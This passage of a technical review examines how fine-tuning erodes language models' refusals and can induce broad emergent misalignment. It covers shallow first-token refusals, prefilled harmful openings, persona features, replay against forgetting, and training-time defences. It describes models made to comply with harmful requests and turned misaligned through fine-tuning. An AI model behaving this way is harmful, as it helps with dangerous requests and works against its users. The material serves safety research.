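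Sharma and Trivedi warn that reversing a behaviour with a patch does not show where in the model the behaviour arises. The patch may work because training changed the layers before it, or because the layers after it can't override the patched state. Copying states in the other direction, to see whether this installs the behaviour, can help distinguish these explanations. They found that some behaviours take many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove. They also point out that behaviour that seems to have been recovered may come from the donor model. This applies to the restored refusals in Guo's experiment, because the patched state came from a model that still refused.

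Other evidence casts doubt on a mechanism confined to later layers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that safety training mostly disrupted features in earlier layers, unlike training on any other task studied. Still, safety training could install refusals in one part of the network and later fine-tuning could override them in another.

### How quickly refusals return

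Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The larger run had also cut Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 66.5 to 30.6 in the version with 256 safety examples, and the repair raised it only to 32.7.

The overriding account predicts fast recovery, but refusals are also easy to teach from scratch. To distinguish recovery from fresh learning, researchers could give the same ten examples to a model with no safety training. They should also check whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, since Guo and colleagues report only general benchmarks after the repair.

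They also made the fine-tuned models begin each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. The attack success rate against Llama fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They infer that the models still have the knowledge needed to refuse. But a similar effect had appeared in an earlier experiment on models that never had safety training.

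### Refusal in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) forced the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin its answers with "I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%, and to 2.1% when the opening was "I apologize, but I cannot". People seldom write the requested instructions after such openings, so a base model has already learned to continue them safely. A fine-tuned model's refusal after a forced apology is therefore poor evidence that any of its safety training survives.

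Safety training can take a shortcut by changing little more than the opening of a model's answers. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between aligned models and their base versions at each token of harmful answers, and found it was far larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

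Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of its responses, where the loss and its gradient were also largest.

To test whether the opening matters causally, they limited how much it could change during fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient for each target token by

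$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the target token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. The paper sets $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the weight is about 0.02 for tokens two to five but 0.89 for later ones, so training can still change the later text almost freely.

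After ordinary training on SAMSum chat summaries, Llama-2's attack success rate was 23.4%. With the constraint it was 3.2%, and the summary quality score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. On school mathematics, ordinary training did little damage, and the constraint lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. These results are better causal evidence than the divergence measurements because the researchers intervened during training. They mainly concern Llama-2, though, since the other model tested, Gemma, lost almost no refusals after harmless fine-tuning.

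Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal is concentrated at the first token of the answer fits well with Guo's account, which concerns depth in the network, because a model runs through all its layers for every token. Guo's group measured the switch at that same first token.

Training can make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 artificial examples, in which answers often began harmfully and then turned into refusals. When the first five tokens of an answer were supplied, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model also lost fewer refusals when later fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training order almost tripled the suppression of harmful text between tokens 20 and 100. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), models also recognise harm deep into an answer. This recognition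 is hard to detect from the answer's own tokens but becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

### Whether the directions behind refusal and honesty survive

Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples may do deeper damage than fine-tuning on harmless data. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) identified a small set of directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations that mediate refusal, then trained the model on ten harmful examples. As training progressed, harmful prompts activated these directions less, newly estimated refusal directions rotated away from the originals, and the attack success rate rose. Many quantities change together during training, so this correlation doesn't show that the changes in these directions caused the rise, but it is evidence against assuming that the refusal mechanism always survives fine-tuning intact.

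Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning does preserve safety behaviour. For Llama-3-8B, losses on individual harmful items before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.995, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary data. But correlation ignores any change that is equal for every item. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful item by the same amount, harmful text would become more probable and the model could become far more dangerous, but the correlation would be exactly 1.

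A steering experiment gives more direct evidence about honesty. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy fine-tuned on risky financial data. Fine-tuning had lowered the score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4%. The direction therefore still worked after fine-tuning. But steering raised the score well above the original, so it did more than undo the damage, and the result doesn't show that losing this direction caused the dishonesty.

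### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the characters that fine-tuning may strengthen in emergent misalignment. This second network re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o's average activations on 44 prompts before and after training on bad answers, and used the comparison to choose the 1,000 most promising features to test. Then they steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

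The strongest feature was a "toxic persona", which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Several other features relate to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned copies. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors. These differences may help explain why different datasets cause different kinds of misbehaviour.

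The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models. More usefully, the feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Monitoring the feature could therefore give a developer some warning before ordinary tests detect a problem.

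*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

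Steering shows that a feature can produce or suppress misalignment, but not that fine-tuning has to use that feature to cause misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers blocked such features while training a model on financial data, and about 32% of its answers were still misaligned after two epochs. Training seems to have produced the same behaviour through another mechanism.

Persona vectors offer a simpler way to look for a character. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and Lambert explains the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to suppress it. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

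$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors can predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. Developers can also use them to screen data before training, by measuring how far each example lies from the model's own behaviour along $v$ and flagging the most extreme ones, some of which ordinary content filters miss. This method requires someone to name the trait first, whereas comparing autoencoder features before and after training can reveal a trait that nobody thought to look for.

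Misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure-code examples and gave it 35 updates on secure code, with four examples in each (140 in total, although they report 120). Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject had therefore reduced the broad misalignment more than the tendency to write insecure code. However, the test questions were ordinary ones, and Dubiński and colleagues' results show that misbehaviour can remain hidden until a prompt resembles the training data.

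Patching suggests that broad misalignment and the habit of giving bad medical advice are closely connected inside the model. Sharma and Trivedi copied internal states from a clean Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct into a version trained on bad medical advice. At layer 20, this reduced broad misalignment from 35.6% to 5.0%, but it also raised the quality of the model's medical advice to 58.3 out of 100, much of the way to the clean model's 81.9. Patching separated the two even this much only in a narrow range of layers.

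### Forgetting in the output embeddings

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the loss of general skills to a very different part of the network, the output embeddings of tokens that rarely occur in the new data. An output embedding is a list of numbers that the model's output step holds for each token in its vocabulary. The match between this list and the model's internal state $h$ determines the token's score.

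The gradient for the embedding $w_t$ of token $t$, when the correct token is $y$, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\big)\,h$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$. If $t$ never appears as the correct answer, the bracket is always positive, so every update lowers the token's score. The gradients are tiny but consistent, and the Adam optimiser magnifies their effect because it divides each step by roughly the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-7}$ produces a step of 91% of the learning rate. Raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ reduces that step to 0.1% of the learning rate. A typical weight elsewhere in the network has a much larger gradient, so the larger $\varepsilon$ would slow it far less.

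Han and colleagues trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. To locate the forgetting, they froze one group of weights at a time. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six models and did not impair the learning of Korean. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed at most 12% in those five models. They then raised $\varepsilon$ for the output embeddings alone, which removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. The eighth collapsed at its normal learning rate, but the change worked at a lower one. Results for one model ranged from 5% to 47% between runs.

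Freezing gives stronger evidence than patching about where training does its damage, because researchers prevent a change and measure the effect. But the results depend heavily on the data. On Alpaca, whose English vocabulary the models already knew well, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two models with separate input and output embeddings. Most of the damage was in the body, where freezing weights also impaired learning. Raising $\varepsilon$ removed 6% to 15% of the forgetting on Alpaca, compared with 30% to 43% on a Korean version. Raising $\varepsilon$ might therefore help a developer greatly when teaching a model a new language, but probably much less when fine-tuning it on English contract summaries.

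Han and colleagues then tried to repair the embeddings by removing the drift that the rare tokens had in common. This reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, apparently because other changes to the same embeddings had begun to compensate for the drift. Lost refusals returned after training on ten examples, but the two tests are not equivalent because Han and colleagues edited weights directly. A little retraining on English might have worked better.

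Words such as "cannot" may be rare in a hundred harmless instructions, so the same drift could in principle suppress refusals. But when Guo patched the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, which kept its own output embeddings, the result was 96.9% of the original refusal margin. Changes to the output embeddings can therefore explain only about 3% of the margin lost at the first token, and the rest must have arisen earlier in the network.

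## Replay and mixed data for keeping general skills

The SFT loss counts only the examples in the new dataset, so an obvious remedy for forgetting is to mix some of the old training data back in. Marek and colleagues used this method, called replay, to preserve the skills of their tiny arithmetic model. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, trace the idea to work by Robins in 1995, who called it rehearsal. Replay is harder with language models because companies seldom publish their training data, so anyone else who fine-tunes the model has to find a substitute.

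### The replay objective

Replay adds a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is a loss on text that resembles the earlier training data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Many developers skip the explicit weight and simply shuffle general text into the dataset. If a fraction $\rho$ of the training steps use replay text, the average gradient is

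$$(1-\rho)\,\nabla L_{\text{new}} + \rho\,\nabla L_{\text{replay}}$$

Apart from the overall step size, this is the same as setting $\lambda = \rho/(1-\rho)$. A dataset that is half replay corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, and one that is 91% replay corresponds to $\lambda = 10$.

The two versions require different amounts of computation. Covering the new data once takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps with replay as without, which is eleven times as many when $\lambda = 10$. With an explicit weight, the replay batches can be small. Marek and colleagues normally made them a quarter of the size of the new-task batches, which adds 25% to the text processed, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Smaller replay batches do make the estimate of the replay gradient noisier.

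The replay term can be the next-token loss, which trains the model to predict the replay text. Alternatively, it can be the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on that text to the current model's, which penalises any change in the predictions.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the original model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. Under the next-token loss, the gradient for a word's score is its probability, minus 1 if it is the word that actually follows. When "the" follows, its gradient is −0.4 and training raises its score. When "a" follows, the gradient for "the" is 0.6 and training lowers it. In text sampled from the model, "the" follows 60% of the time and the two effects cancel:

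$$0.6\times(-0.4) + 0.4\times 0.6 = 0$$

Suppose the original model gives "the" a 60% probability in some context, but in replay text from another source "the" follows only 30% of the time. The average gradient on the word's logit is then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the replay text itself pulls the model away from its old behaviour. With a KL penalty, the gradient is the word's current probability minus its original one, so it is zero until the model starts to drift, whatever the source of the text.

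Computing the penalty requires an extra pass through a frozen copy of the original model to get its probabilities for every replay token. The penalty preserves the original model's mistakes as well as its skills.

### Replay text sampled from the model

Marek and colleagues generated replay text by sampling from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning, using no stored examples and no prompt beyond an opening marker. They tested this on a 205-million-parameter model, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With $\lambda = 10$, the KL penalty gave the least forgetting of the methods they compared, and sampled text worked as well as the real pretraining data. The next-token loss did only slightly worse.

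The gap was much larger in a finished assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. An assistant is awkward to sample from because it has learned to answer prompts and may not be able to write them, so they gave it only the marker that opens a document in pretraining. It produced text much like pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. They used Olmo 3's pretraining data as an alternative source because Meta has not released its own.

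Replaying either source with the KL penalty almost completely prevented forgetting, but replaying the Olmo data with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model had to learn a second new distribution in addition to Verilog, as we would expect from the example with "the" and "a". A developer who mixes in public text and trains on it with the usual next-token loss may therefore make forgetting worse.

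The study measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Joshi and colleagues found that high learning rates damaged written answers far more than multiple-choice ones. Replaying documents could plausibly preserve what Llama knows about science but not how it holds a conversation, and these tests would not detect that loss.

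### Replay text in the form of conversations

Ding and Wang sampled conversations instead. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way. Llama and two other models, such as GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, each wrote three answers to every request. The same three models scored all nine answers, and Ding and Wang kept the best. The final mixture was 83% general data and 17% medical questions and answers, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 4.9. They trained on it for one epoch with the next-token loss.

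They compared this with eight public instruction datasets in the same proportion. The table shows some of the results. The average also includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| General data in the mixture | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard mathematics | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 46.74 | 80.99 | 23.34 | 39.00 |
| GenQA | 43.33 | 80.43 | 15.41 | 35.91 |
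| OpenHermes 2.5 | 45.63 | 82.33 | 15.62 | 37.09 |
| Evol-Instruct | 45.76 | 82.52 | 22.30 | 38.81 |
| Llama's requests, one answer each from Llama | 46.11 | 81.31 | 23.11 | 38.81 |
| Llama's requests, best of nine answers | 46.73 | 81.93 | 23.29 | 39.21 |

All eight public datasets lowered the average, mostly by reducing mathematics scores, although most of them improved instruction-following. This fits the Verilog result, where training on substitute text with the next-token loss damaged skills that the text covered poorly. Ding and Wang conclude that matching the model's original mix of requests matters most. Their figures only partly support this, because the best public dataset tied with the purely self-generated one. The further gain of 0.4 points came from better answers, some written by stronger models, so part of it came from teaching Llama something new.

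A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with training on medical data alone. Without it, we can't tell how much forgetting the replay prevented, and at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$ there may have been little forgetting to prevent. The results also include no medical scores, so they don't show whether the model learned the new task while keeping the old ones.

### Faster training

A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, as Joshi and colleagues found, but it takes more training steps. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, lowering the rate past a certain point added steps without further reducing forgetting.

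Replay can limit forgetting without the extra training steps that a low learning rate needs. Marek and colleagues trained models of 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, stopping each run at the same Spanish loss and recording how long it took. To save time, they implemented replay by mixing English and Spanish text in the same batch and using the next-token loss. This let a high learning rate reach the target much sooner, with little of the forgetting it would otherwise cause. Lowering the rate reduced forgetting further, even with replay. The test used real pretraining data and very small models, so it doesn't show whether a company could safely fine-tune a large assistant at several times the usual rate with only sampled text to protect it.

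### Models with no room left

Replay can preserve old predictions only if some setting of the weights fits both the old data and the new. Language models store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter, according to earlier work cited by Marek and colleagues, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. If pretrained for long enough, the model could fill that space, and it could then learn new material only by overwriting some of what it had stored.

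Two models of the same size had been trained on different amounts of text. The first had seen 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a training budget, and the second had seen 17,000. With a KL penalty on sampled text, the first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In a wider set of runs, every model could reach the target Spanish loss under a weak penalty, but with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 epochs.

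Limited capacity explains the model's failure to reach its target better than slow optimisation does. Marek and colleagues trained the same small architecture on both languages together from the start, until it stopped improving, and it still couldn't achieve a low loss on both. The extreme ratio of training tokens to parameters also has some basis in practice. Companies often train small models far beyond the usual ratio because small models are cheap to run, and Marek and colleagues put the highest ratios at about 60,000 tokens per parameter.

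Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found signs that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a public model, saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model responds to instructions. It was also about 2% worse on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge, roughly level with a version pretrained on half as much text.

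The learning rate for each version was tuned for the best score on the new task, which tends to favour settings that cause forgetting. That could explain some of the loss in general skills but not the lower AlpacaEval score, since AlpacaEval measured the new task. The same set-up showed no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. The larger model may not have been trained on enough tokens to show the effect.

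OLMo's learning rate also fell as pretraining went on, so the saved versions differed in more than the amount of text they had trained on. To remove this complication, Springer, Goyal and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters and brought each one's learning rate down to zero. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. At first, longer pretraining still helps the fine-tuned model because the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Past some point, the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and this happens sooner with larger changes to the weights.

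Lack of capacity can't fully explain this, because random noise contains nothing to learn. A heavily trained model therefore seems to have two separate problems. Any change to the weights disturbs its predictions more easily, and it may lack the capacity to learn new material. Replay should help with the first problem by steering training towards weight changes that preserve old predictions, but it can't add capacity.

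Marek and colleagues pretrained models to the same English loss at different learning rates, and those trained at higher rates forgot less afterwards. Replay usually affected forgetting more than model size did. A KL penalty with $\lambda = 10$ removed most of the forgetting across models with different sizes and amounts of pretraining.

### Replay that improves the new task

Replay is used to protect old skills, but it can also help with the new task, as Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of target data from Flan (instructions), FineMath (mathematics) or StarCoder (program code). Each run used 4 billion tokens in total, so any replay during fine-tuning left fewer tokens for pretraining. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the learning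 rate and the number of passes through the target data for the version without replay.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so they converted them into amounts of data. They trained a reference model on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve to its loss:

$$\hat L_{\text{ref}}(D) = aD^{b} + c$$

Reading the curve backwards gives the amount of data at which the reference method would match any given loss. If $L(S)$ is the loss that training method $S$ reaches, the improvement of method $S_2$ over method $S_1$ is

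$$\frac{\hat L_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(L(S_2)\big)}{\hat L_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(L(S_1)\big)}$$

A value of 1.87 means fine-tuning without replay would need about 7.5 million target tokens to do as well as replay did with 4 million. This estimate assumes that ordinary fine-tuning gains from extra data at the same rate as the reference method.

They also tried mid-training, in which the target data comes at the end of pretraining under one continuous learning-rate schedule. The first column below compares replay with ordinary fine-tuning. The other two compare it with mid-training that uses no replay and keeps all the target data for the end.

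| Target data | Fine-tuning with replay | Mid-training with replay | Mid-training with replay and some target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| FineMath | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| StarCoder | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

(One caption in the paper attaches 1.87 and 2.06 to mathematics, but the detailed results give both for Flan.)

Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons why replay helps. The loss jumps during the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the jump or allow more time to recover from it. Replay may also discourage the model from overfitting a small dataset. They illustrate the second idea with a linear model of 400 weights, which did worse than random guessing when trained on a few noisy examples. Adding old examples corrected this, and a standard penalty on large weights worked even better. In language models, the nearest equivalent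 to that penalty, weight decay, helped much less than replay, so the linear model captures only part of what happens.

They then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models on two tasks, using public data in place of Meta's. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on recordings of people using websites, reached an accuracy of 32.86% without replay. Mixing in general conversations improved this by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in recordings from a different web-navigation dataset. The scoring was offline, so it doesn't measure how often the model would complete a task on a live site. They also trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying general web text improved its accuracy on common-sense questions in Basque by up to 2%. Both gains are for the best of several replay fractions, but a wide range of fractions helped with Basque, so that result depends less on the exact fraction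 chosen.

These gains may not come with better retention. The web-navigation test used conversations from OpenHermes and UltraChat, both of which lowered average general scores when Ding and Wang used them with the larger Llama. OpenHermes 2.5 also cut that model's score on hard mathematics by about a third. A developer who chose replay data by its effect on the new task could easily pick a dataset that damages other skills.

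Kotha and Liang conclude that replay helps most when the target data is rare in pretraining. Their best evidence comes from StarCoder under the continuous schedule, where the amount of replay had a large effect when all the code came at the end, but replay didn't help and sometimes did harm when three-quarters of the code had appeared earlier. Rarity is a less reliable guide when comparing subjects. Their web text contained almost no code, yet in ordinary fine-tuning code benefited least from replay and could be mixed with the least of it before results suffered. A developer with a rare kind of data therefore has good reason to try replay, but can't infer the size of the benefit from the data's rarity.

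### The cost of finding a mixture

In an 8-billion-parameter fine-tuning run, the extra steps for replay are usually affordable. Finding the right proportion can cost more. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetune Once*, argue that the best ratio for one subject rarely suits another, so developers have to search again each time. Trying every ratio of new to general data from 1:1 to 1:$N$ means processing

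$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(1+n) = \frac{N(N+3)}{2}$$

times as much text as the new dataset contains. Even a short search over 1:1, 1:3 and 1:5 takes 12 times as much.

They propose computing the effect of the general data once and reusing it. They run the original model over general text with the learning rate set to zero, so nothing changes, and store the average gradient $\hat g$. During fine-tuning, each step mixes this with the current gradient on the new data, $g_t$:

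$$\gamma_t\,\hat g + (1-\gamma_t)\,g_t$$

The share $\gamma_t$ falls steadily to zero by the end of training. The method also adjusts each step's size according to how closely the two gradients align, and starts from a learning rate of only $1\times10^{-7}$. Tang, Liu and colleagues report a 5.8% improvement over ordinary data mixing on a score that combines new and general skills, with 91.0% fewer GPU hours.

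A stored gradient is a weaker safeguard than replay because it stays fixed as the model drifts from its old behaviour, whereas the replay gradient changes to counter the drift. If the original model were already at its best on the general text, the stored gradient would be zero and would have no effect. The method can therefore work only to the extent that the original model could still improve on that text, and the tiny learning rate may account for much of the retention.

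### Adding the new data during pretraining

Another option is to include some of the specialised data in pretraining. The model should then need a smaller change later, so it should forget less. Kotha and Liang found lower losses on general web text when some of the target data came earlier, and also when they used replay. On the new task, replay alone achieved 67.4% of the best available gain for mathematics and 46.0% for Flan, measured on a logarithmic scale. For code, moving data earlier added nothing.

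The learning-rate schedule made a larger difference than either. Even without replay, mid-training was 2.77 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning for Flan, 6.37 times for mathematics and 9.92 times for code. Kotha and Liang think this is because fine-tuning normally begins by raising the learning rate again and discarding the optimiser's record of past gradients. They ask companies to release models from before the final drop in learning rate, which would give outsiders some of the benefit.

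Few developers can repeat pretraining for one dataset. The expense might be worthwhile for a company that could then serve a smaller model to many users. However, a small dataset would have to be repeated many times in a long pretraining run, and in these experiments the models began to overfit after about 32 repetitions.

### Keeping the original model in use

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, leave the damaged fine-tuned model unchanged and let it answer the user's question first. The original model, which they call the parent, then receives the question and that answer and writes the final reply. They instruct the parent to use the first answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks a requirement of the task. The method requires no retraining or access to the weights, so it works with models that are already public.

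The comparison covered 19 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models: eight for mathematics, eight for coding and three for estimating the nutritional content of meals. Fine-tuning lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. The table gives averages for some of the tests.

| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Parent with fine-tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics models) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
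| IFEval (mathematics models) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding models) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval (coding models) | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Questions in a conversation (coding models) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Error in nutrition estimates, lower is better | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Recognising that a text isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The figure of 33.2 points is a plain average of 11 measures, and it depends heavily on two from the nutrition models that fell by more than 75 points. These test whether a model recognises that a text is not about food and whether it replies in the user's language. Without them, the average is 23.7. Both are crude checks for stock phrases such as "contributes about", which the models had learned from 40,000 English meal descriptions. Assigning carbohydrates to "Hello, world!" is a real failure, but it looks more like a fixed habit of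 answering than a broad loss of ability. Tang, Hua and colleagues trained these models at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, which caused little forgetting in Joshi's tool-use runs, but for ten epochs instead of two.

With both models in use, the parent kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general performance. A second attempt alone doesn't explain this, because a parent given its own first answer remained poor at nutrition. The combination also solved some problems that neither model solved alone. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, the parent got both the mathematics and the formatting right 21.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 15.1% of the time. Always picking the better of their two answers would have given 27.2%, while the combined method reached 30.7%.

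Tang, Hua and colleagues describe the extra computation as modest because the second reply is usually short. For mathematics and coding models, the method generated at most 13% more tokens than running the fine-tuned model alone. But on one reading test, the coding models generated an average of 10,799 tokens before the parent gave an answer of about eight tokens. A service that handled many ordinary questions this way would generate a lot of unnecessary reasoning, whereas replay adds no computation after training.

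### Refusals

The replay experiments in this section measured general knowledge, reasoning or loss on ordinary text, and none reported whether a model still refused dangerous requests. There is little reason to assume it would, because documents about clinical trials or Cinderella contain hardly any dangerous requests. To preserve refusals, the replay data would probably need to include such requests, which is the idea behind mixing safety examples into fine-tuning.

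Tang, Hua and colleagues did test safety, and their method mostly failed. They took seven public models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, and showed each one's answers to harmful requests to its parent, the original model, before the parent answered. The parents gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time on their own and 62.3% of the time after seeing the altered models' answers, compared with 71.1% for the altered models themselves. The researchers suggest that the instructions lead the parent to check whether an answer meets the requirements of the task before considering whether it should help at all. Results varied between models. Qwen3-4B showed almost no recovery, while the harmful rate for Gemma-4-12B fell from 70.8% in the altered model to 46.8% with the method. A model that had lost its refusals through harmless fine-tuning might produce less persuasive answers, but its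 parent would be working under the same instructions.

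## Mixed data and constraints for keeping alignment

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't spot every dataset that would make a model broadly misaligned, but it can change the training by mixing in examples of good behaviour or restricting what the model learns. The gentler training that Schreiber and Goldstein tried takes fewer resources. However, stopping early worked poorly when the fine-tuning data was bad medical advice, so developers need further defences.

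### Five defences on the same data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences that a fine-tuning service could apply to any customer's data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 32-billion-parameter version on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security. Each run was one epoch of LoRA on 5,400 examples, at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$. The defences work as follows:

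- A KL penalty adds to the loss 0.1 times the KL divergence between the original model and the one in training, measured on the customer's own examples.
- A feature-distance penalty (LDIFS) adds the squared distance between the two models' internal activations at every fifth layer.
- Persona steering adds an "evil" persona vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector already supplies the malice, so the weights have less need to learn it.
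- Inoculation prompting does the same with words. During training, the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) tells the model that it is evil, and the developer then drops the prompt.
- Interleaving mixes in helpful answers to harmless requests from a public dataset. Kaczér and colleagues tried amounts from 1% to 50% of the customer's data and settled on 5%.

The tests used Betley's eight questions, each in three formats, and held-out questions about the training subject. The table gives percentages averaged over the four subjects. "Broad" means misaligned answers to the general questions, and "narrow" means misaligned answers about the training subject.

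| Defence | Broad, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Narrow, 7B | Broad, 32B | Narrow, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Interleaving, model's own answers | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 | 5.1 | 42.9 |
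| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |
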